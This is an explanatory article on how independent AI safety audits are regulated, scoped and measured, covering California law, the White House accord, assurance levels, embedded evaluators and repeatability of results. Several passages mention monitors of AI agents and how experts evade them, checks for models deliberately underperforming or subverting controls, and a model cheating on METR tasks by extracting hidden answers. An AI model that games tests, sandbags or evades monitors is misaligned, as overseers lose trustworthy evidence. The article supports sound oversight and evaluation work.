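California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may check whether the controls on an AI system meet state law. Auditors may also seek a higher, voluntary status as an independent verification organisation. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit, but a developer that does may reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm.

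To register, an auditor must submit an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This probably won't make audits uniform, because two auditors could cite the same standards, write different procedures and both meet the requirement. But auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so a later reviewer could work out why two auditors disagreed.

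Lawmakers had considered a more centralised arrangement in an earlier version of SB 813. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that version would have created a state commission to write the standards and procedures for AI audits. It would have written minimum standards, based on California's legal requirements, and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond the minimum.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered his administration to implement them faster. The Government Operations Agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also called for expert advice on further changes to state law. One would place verifiers inside the companies.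 Another would have developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments checked under standards that a verification organisation itself deems adequate, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November, and four outside experts advised on it. Under its plan, the state would set baseline standards for all AI developers instead of leaving them to the companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous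 OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state standards would refer to national and international ones, and that officials might assign auditors so that companies no longer choose their own. The report covers only catastrophic risk, not harms such as discrimination and damage to children's mental health.

This would give auditors a common requirement, but they might still test it differently. Suppose the state required developers to detect unauthorised actions by their internal agents "reliably". One verifier might plant 200 ordinary incidents and find that a developer's monitor flags 92% of them. Another might hire an expert to evade the same monitor and find that it flags 60% of the expert's attempts. The developer would pass with the first verifier and fail with the second, though neither made a mistake. To prevent this, the state would have to approve the test procedure as well as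 the standard, or have every verifier run some of the same tests.

The proposal isn't law. In late November, Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom had draft legislation ready and wanted lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office. Lawmakers were due back in Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention audit standards.

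### The White House accord and Congress

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September is a single page. National Law Review describes its four layers of control, which for the invented monitor would work roughly like this:

1. **Internal controls.** The developer runs the monitor during training and deployment, and watches for problems such as models that break into other systems.
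2. **An internal team.** Staff check whether the monitor operates as intended and whether anyone repairs the faults.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent assesses whether the monitor really does operate as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive the reports of both groups and see that the company deals with the problems.

The phrase "as intended" is the weak point, because the company decides what its measures are intended to do. A developer that intended its monitor to catch only the crudest attempts could pass at every layer. The accord also sets no auditor qualifications, test methods or reporting requirements, and companies don't have to publish the results. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

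Companies have begun to act on it anyway. ITPro reports that OpenAI counts the outside assessments it announced in November towards its commitments. METR's share is two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

On 3 December the signatories met administration officials and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Board committees should also meet by the end of January to review compliance. An auditor could start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. This may be useful if the auditor points out which draft standards can't be tested, but an auditor who helps write a standard is no longer a neutral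 judge of whether it is good enough.

The federal government has its own criteria for frontier models, but the public can't read them. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) asked the administration to publish its framework so that Congress could draw on it. The reasons for keeping test items secret apply much less to the criteria. People outside the process learn almost nothing from a statement that a model passed if they don't know what it had to achieve.

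A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would write testing requirements into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, supported it, and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called in September for a committee vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A federal law could also affect Illinois, where SB 315 lets the state accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if, among other conditions, the federal rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

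### European and technical standards

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to a rule on agreement. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter calls for model evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to a footnote in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

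In a test of the invented monitor, internal validity would mean the 92% reflects the monitor's performance and not, say, a logging fault that counted some alerts twice. External validity would mean the monitor does about as well on real incidents. Reproducibility would mean another evaluator who ran the test would get a similar result.

To apply the last requirement, someone has to decide how close two results must be to count as "similar". If the other evaluator gets 88%, the difference may be due to chance, or one evaluator may have set up the test badly. The 90% requirement lies between the two figures, so whether the monitor passes depends on which one is used. The appendix concerns model evaluations, which are only part of the evidence in an audit, so two auditors could reproduce every test result and still disagree about whether the company keeps its promises.

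The International Network published its guide for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers, in July 2026. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Several of the guide's recommendations would bring two evaluators' results closer together. Under these recommendations, evaluators should define in advance what they are measuring, use the same scoring rules and graders when they compare models, and check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample. If they adjust the test during testing, they should record each change and its effect.

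The guide doesn't ask evaluators to standardise everything. Finding the most a model can do may require tailoring the instructions to that model, because instructions that suit one model can make another look weak. The same problem would arise when testing a monitor with attacks. A fixed set of attacks makes two audits easy to compare, but a skilled attacker who adapts to the monitor gives a better idea of how it could fail. Giving auditors more freedom to adapt also makes the result depend more on who does the audit.

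For safety audits, the main difficulty is how much the guide leaves out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes:

- tests of safeguards, including attempts to break them
- tests of agents that use tools or carry out long tasks
- assessments that need experts in a field to judge a model's work
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
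- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task
- open-world evaluations, a method that is still emerging
- advice on building new evaluations
- the interpretation of results

The first two exclusions cover planting incidents to test a monitor of AI agents, and the last covers deciding whether 88% and 92% agree. The Network chose automated tests partly because new evaluators are likely to begin with them, and it says that many of the practices also apply to agents. For agent tests, it refers readers to other work, including an example protocol from METR and NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide from the US standards institute. The Network based much of its own advice on that draft.

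ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI. If a company runs a monitor for safety incidents, an auditor working to this standard would ask who is responsible for it, whether the company has assessed the risks, and whether managers review the results and correct faults. These questions are mostly about whether a safeguard is in place and operates. In principle, a company could earn a certificate with a monitor that catches 60% of incidents, if it measured the figure honestly and had a plan to improve it. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It may make certifiers more consistent, but it doesn't specify what share of incidents a monitor must catch.

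Evaluators and developers have also written guidance for themselves. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, covers the conditions they work under, such as their independence and access. The Frontier Model Forum's report helps developers decide what kind of outside assessment they need. Neither document gives auditors a way to judge whether 87% is good enough.

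### Who should write the criteria?

Companies write most of the criteria today, either in their safety frameworks or in the contract with the auditor. They know their systems best and can revise a requirement within days of finding a new kind of failure. National Law Review presents the related argument that detailed government rules could soon be obsolete, so it may be better to require effective controls and let independent parties test them. But a company can choose criteria it already meets. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." Using an outside auditor only partly addresses her complaint if the company still writes the criteria.

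Developers could write the criteria jointly. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and draws its funding from them. Common criteria would prevent any company from gaining an advantage by promising less than its rivals, but the members might choose criteria that they can all meet easily. American brokers have less freedom to do this because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has to approve most of their regulator's rules. A body for AI developers would be much less convincing without such a supervisor.

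Auditors have a good claim to write the test procedures, since they know what a test can and can't show, but they also want developers to invite them back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compares the situation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could choose whichever agency gave them the rating they wanted. If every auditor wrote its own criteria, a developer could similarly choose one with easy criteria. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund assessors.

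Standards bodies can bring all these groups together, and Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, has urged countries and AI companies to form standards committees. Setting standards is difficult partly for scientific reasons. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Committees can't standardise measurements that nobody yet knows how to make, but they could settle simpler matters now, such as whether fifty commands in one attempted theft count as one incident or fifty.

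The case for governments setting the tolerance is that people outside the contract bear the risk. When a developer and an auditor agree that a monitor may miss one unauthorised action in ten, the people whose systems an escaped agent might attack have no part in the agreement. An elected government can at least claim to decide on their behalf. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns, in Jefferson Public Radio's report, that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan replies that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Both are probably right. If the law required monitors to catch 90% of unauthorised actions, many developers would aim for that and stop there, but without a legal minimum some would stop much earlier.

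Much of this dispute would be easier to settle if people treated the criteria as separate parts that different parties could set. For the monitor, a government could set the acceptable number of missed incidents, and a standards body could define an incident and how to count them. The developer would supply a complete list of its agents, and the auditor would choose the secret incidents. California's proposal is fairly close to this, except that each verifier would write its own test method. It also depends on officials who understand the technology well enough to choose a sensible number and who will change it when audits show it was wrong.

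## How access and depth limit what an audit can conclude

Even with good criteria, an auditor can conclude only what the evidence supports, and the developer controls most of it. An auditor who spends three weeks questioning a model learns little about how the company handles alarms at night. Accountants therefore tie the wording of a conclusion to the amount of work behind it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

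In an annual audit, accountants test records, confirm balances with banks and count stock until they have enough evidence for reasonable assurance. They state positively that, in their opinion, the accounts are fair in all material respects. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, so an auditor can still miss a well-hidden fraud.

A review of half-year accounts is cheaper than a full audit. The accountants mostly question management and look for figures that don't fit together, so a review gives only limited assurance. International standards require them to word their conclusion negatively, by saying that nothing has come to their attention that makes them believe the accounts are materially wrong.

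A safety auditor could use either form for the invented developer, which claims that its monitor flags at least 90% of unauthorised actions by internal agents:

- **Limited assurance.** "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the monitor flags fewer than 90% of unauthorised actions."
- **Reasonable assurance.** "In our opinion, the monitor flags at least 90% of unauthorised actions."

An auditor might read the developer's test report, question a few engineers, and then sign the first statement, which would give the developer a clean report. Signing the second would take more work, because the auditor would have to test the monitor's accuracy and coverage, and would then find that it flags only about 87% of all attempts.

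Illinois's audit law will require auditors to say whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its duties. A yes is a positive statement, which probably needs something close to reasonable assurance.

Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want safety auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without adequate justification.

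### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI developers. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, relies less on the company's word and can rule out more sources of error. The level does not measure how safe the company is, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time | Typical access | Can detect | Can miss | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness |
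|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Remote queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents, basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals, samples of logs, safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | Negligence, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined, cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
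| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting, large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks don't know | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

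The estimates date from January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues consider the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and they assume in their dates for both that large investments begin soon.

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, and asks staff who reports to whom. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a conclusion in which a three-week evaluation through remote access found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Limited assurance conclusions use the same negative wording. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call this work an audit.

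An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks whether a model deliberately underperforms on tests. The auditor also checks that the examined model is the one in use, and compares release records with the written policy. The example conclusion is that the auditors reproduced the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one deployment. This is a positive statement, but it doesn't cover the next deployment.

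AAL-3 auditors monitor training, deployment and computing use in real time and review major decisions as they are made. They could conclude that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. An auditor who sees only samples could not conclude this, because it requires accounting for nearly all of the company's computing power. The conclusion still depends on the monitoring equipment working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

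AAL-4 comes from arms control verification, where inspectors assume that the other side may cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. They could then confirm that a company had obeyed a restriction on training models for dangerous tasks, even though it might have tried to evade the restriction. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this much certainty for an agreement between the United States and China.

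### Why results from different levels don't compare

Suppose three auditors examine the invented monitor in the same month. The AAL-1 auditor plants 200 incidents in a test copy and reports that the monitor flags 92% of them. The AAL-2 auditor also samples the live logs, finds that the monitor covers 95% of agent activity, assumes that unauthorised attempts are spread evenly, and reports that the monitor flags 87% of attempts. The AAL-3 auditor examines the unmonitored activity, finds that 20% of the attempts occur there, and reports 74%.

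All three are right about what they measured. The 92% covers the traffic the monitor receives, while the 74% covers the whole company. A reader who saw 92% one year and 74% the next might think the monitor had got worse, when the developer had only given the auditors more access.

Comparing companies by their audit results could also penalize developers that give auditors more access. A developer that admits AAL-3 auditors will probably receive a longer list of faults than a rival that allows three weeks of remote queries, so customers who only count faults will prefer the rival.

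A clean report from a deep audit is stronger evidence of safety than one from a shallow audit. In an invented example, 100 of 200 developers have a serious hidden flaw. A shallow audit finds such a flaw 20% of the time and a deep audit finds it 90% of the time, and neither reports a flaw that isn't there. The shallow audit clears 180 developers, of which 80 (44%) have a flaw. The deep audit clears 110, of which 10 (9%) have one. A reader who doesn't know which audit took place can't tell whether "we found no serious flaw" should be reassuring.

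An audit report should therefore disclose at least:

- which systems and versions the auditors examined, and between which dates
- what access they had, and what they asked for and did not get
- how much of the available material they examined, and by what methods
- which facts rest only on the company's word
- who could change or approve the text, and whether any removed material affects the conclusions

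Some of this is already becoming standard advice. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, its access to tools and the software around it among the things assessments need to disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), aims to make evaluations easier to interpret consistently and compare.

In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed the model versions, access to their raw reasoning and questionnaire answers it received from OpenAI. It also stated that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. The approval requirement weakens the report, but readers at least know about it.

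After reviewing OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, METR and Redwood Research gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to a Reuters report published by CNA. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. A reader therefore could not judge whether any missing material would change the summary's conclusions.

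### What evaluators asked for

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

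More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and developers don't own them, govern them or do other significant business with them.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Each developer hosts more than one organisation and lets them say where they disagree, including with its own staff.
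3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the board without a filter. Redactions are time-limited and only protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Unflattering findings don't lead to lawsuits or a loss of funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

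The signatories include staff of several evaluation organisations, among them Transluce and METR, which would benefit from such terms.

 

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they visit, what terms bind both sides, what they publish, and whom they alert to a serious problem. Each has a range of options. For example, the developer could have full control over the timing of visits, or some visits could be unannounced, and publication could range from nothing to a detailed report.

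They recommend continuous assessment, access equal to that of employees who do similar risk work, and detailed public reports at least quarterly. A developer that refuses a request for information should give the evaluator a specific reason. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body. Evaluators should say whether any redaction matters to their conclusions.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

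Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

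Anthropic is developing three tiers of third-party evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. It has published reviews of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research.

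OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. Their terms, next to METR's at Anthropic, are as follows:

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | No end date reported | Like risk staff, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly |
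| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their controls | Four months | Agreed models and periods, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | None reported | Model versions and records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations | Six weeks | Selected models and documents, approved researchers | Nothing about internal-only models |
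| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | None reported | "Deep access", not defined further | Findings as the work progresses, after redaction |

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their first assessment with a second, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would also cover how evaluation results affect release decisions. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a broader assessment of monitoring but have not settled its scope, according to thezvi.

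Apollo's access terms with OpenAI affect what it can conclude. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, threaten security or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio's site.

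Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose the same rule applies at the invented developer, and an engineer tells the auditor that colleagues close alerts at weekends without reading them. The logs record when each alert was closed but not whether anyone read it. If the developer declines to attest, the auditor can't publish the engineer's account. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

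### Is this employee-level access?

Critics say OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees tell outsiders what the outsiders have missed. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly.

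Korbak is one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired before the announcement. The stated reason, according to thezvi, involved inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration; thezvi takes no position on whether the firings were justified. Either way, remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor, even one on the approved list.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what outsiders investigate and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Even so, the different terms matter for comparisons, because four reports produced under four sets of terms won't give a single view of the company.

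OpenAI says that embedded evaluations lack standards and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are examining.

On the published terms, the critics are right about the pledge. An employee can read colleagues' messages and follow up a chance remark. OpenAI also acknowledges that METR's scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. But Ahmad's defence has some merit for narrow questions. Apollo may not need Slack to check whether a training exercise rewarded a model for evading its controls, though it would need Slack or similar access to find out whether managers had ignored warnings about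 that exercise.

Anthropic's terms give METR access much closer to an employee's, but they would still not meet AAL-3 (high assurance). METR can't see the models' architecture, and AAL-3 would also require several accredited auditors and payment from a source other than the company.

### Access is not evidence

Auditors who have access to evidence still need enough people to examine it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of the arrangement, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks host whole teams of resident examiners.

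The Hugging Face investigation had the same difficulty. The investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis but considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results often lacked key details, were wrong or were very hard to understand. More transcripts would not have solved this problem without more people or better tools to analyse them.

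How much access an auditor needs also depends on the conclusion the audit is meant to support. One METR employee needed only three weeks to find several new vulnerabilities in some of Anthropic's monitoring systems, because a single working attack proves that a weakness exists. To conclude that no serious weakness remains, an auditor would have to search widely, with enough skill and time that failing to find one is good evidence that none exists. A developer that offers six weeks and a list of approved staff may therefore receive useful criticism, but it can't expect much assurance that its systems have no serious weaknesses.

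## How far auditors differ when they examine the same thing

Two auditors with the same access could still report 92% and 88% for the invented monitor, on either side of the promised 90%. A reader needs to know how much such results usually vary, and why, to judge what the disagreement means.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and bias

Laboratories that measure the same sample distinguish three properties of their results:

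- **Repeatability** is how closely results agree when the same auditor repeats the same check under the same conditions.
- **Reproducibility** is how closely results agree when different auditors check the same thing.
- **Bias** is a consistent error in one direction. A shop scale that always reads seven grams too high has excellent repeatability and is still wrong.

Audit results vary for at least five reasons, and an auditor who just repeats the check will notice only some of them.

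| Source | Invented example | Does it show when one auditor repeats the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Items sampled | One auditor happens to plant easier incidents | Yes, if the auditor draws new incidents |
| Randomness of the model | The monitor flags an incident on one run and misses it on the next | Yes |
| Test set-up | The monitor can read the agent's reasoning in one test but not in the other | No |
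| Scoring rule | One auditor counts a late alert as a catch, the other as a miss | No |
| Auditor's judgement | Two auditors disagree about whether a vague alert describes the incident | Partly, since people also change their minds |

The margin of error in a report usually covers the first two sources and leaves out the rest. If the sources are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

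variance between auditors' results = repeatability variance + variance from differences between auditors

If two auditors each test a monitor with a true catch rate of 92% by planting 200 randomly drawn incidents, sampling alone gives each result a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. If differences in set-up and scoring contribute a standard deviation of 4 points, the total is √(1.9² + 4²), or about 4.4 points. Planting 400 incidents each would reduce the total only to about 4.2. The auditors would reduce it much more by agreeing on how to run and score the test.

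### The joint testing exercises

Government AI safety institutes have run three exercises that come close to several laboratories measuring the same sample. The institutes belong to the network that published the July 2026 guide to automated testing. The first exercise was a pilot, which the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), presented as a proof of concept. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, held in February 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one on AI agents.

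| Exercise | Models | Who did what | What it mainly compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | The US, UK and Singapore institutes each ran the same public tests | Testers |
| February 2025, languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Singapore ran the tests in ten languages, Japan and Australia reran one language each, and the institutes graded the answers | Graders |
| 2025, agents: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | Singapore ran the main tests, and the institutes graded the results in nine languages | Graders |
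| 2025, agents: hacking | Two unnamed open models | The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests and varied the settings | Settings |

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the scores no longer matter much. The reasons for the differences still do.

### Differences in set-up

In the pilot, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples of school mathematics problems and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the US test and 89.9% in Singapore's, where it made nearly three times as many mistakes.

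The institutes shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answers differently, and they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they corrected this, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%. Rerunning the test in Singapore would probably not have exposed the problem, because the same settings would have produced a similarly low score.

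On a reading test, the institutes varied their instructions on purpose:

| Institute | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, with no worked examples | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four worked examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed and tuned to this test, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The gap between the UK and US institutes' results is more than twenty times either institute's stated margin. A reader who saw only one result and its small margin would have trusted it far too much.

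Debugging would not close this gap, because the UK institute measured how well the model reads with plain instructions, while the US institute measured how well it reads after someone has worked on the instructions.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, show a much larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The higher score cost about $19,000 to produce, and the lower one about $26,000.

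The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. That is 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra suggest that the effect is real.

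A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

Of Astra's two scores, the one from the Standard harness is better for comparing models, since every model gets the same help, while the higher one is a better guide to what an attacker could do with the model.

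### Randomness and faulty tests

In the hacking part of the agent exercise, each model's results varied widely even when the tester changed nothing. Two models attempted each of 79 puzzles ten times, and in each puzzle the agent had to find a hidden piece of text. One model solved 39 of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did the same on 45. An auditor who allowed only one attempt per puzzle would have recorded a result that was more or less due to chance on about half of them.

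Variation between repeated attempts is the easiest kind to reduce, because averaging their results works. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Unlike in the pilot, most changes to the set-up had little effect. The success rate didn't change significantly when testers reworded the instructions or removed one of the agent's tools, partly because the agents found simple ways around the missing tool. The testers varied only a few settings on two models, so such choices may still matter in other cases. The results suggest that auditors will find it hard to predict which details matter, and should first try a few variations on a small sample.

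Some failures came from the test environment. Missing files, unresponsive services and other signs of trouble appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Two auditors who used that puzzle would have agreed with each other, but both would have underestimated the model.

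Testers can also make errors when they write up their results. In the detailed results, raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, makes Model E worse but hardly affects Model F. The report's key findings swap the two models, and so does *International joint testing exercise*, the summary on the UK AI Security Institute's website.

### A scoring rule that changes the result

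One auditor can also get very different results from the same data, depending on the scoring rule. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
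|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not reported here |

The middle row comes from a report in R&D World, which also quotes METR as saying that it does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Values above 270 hours are far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

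The three rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure shows what Sol achieves by permitted means. If cheating counts as success, the score is closer to what Sol can achieve by any means, although finding a leaked answer isn't the same as being able to do the work. Both are reasonable to measure, but an auditor who chose the rule after seeing the results could pick almost any conclusion. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so differences in set-up and scoring can compound.

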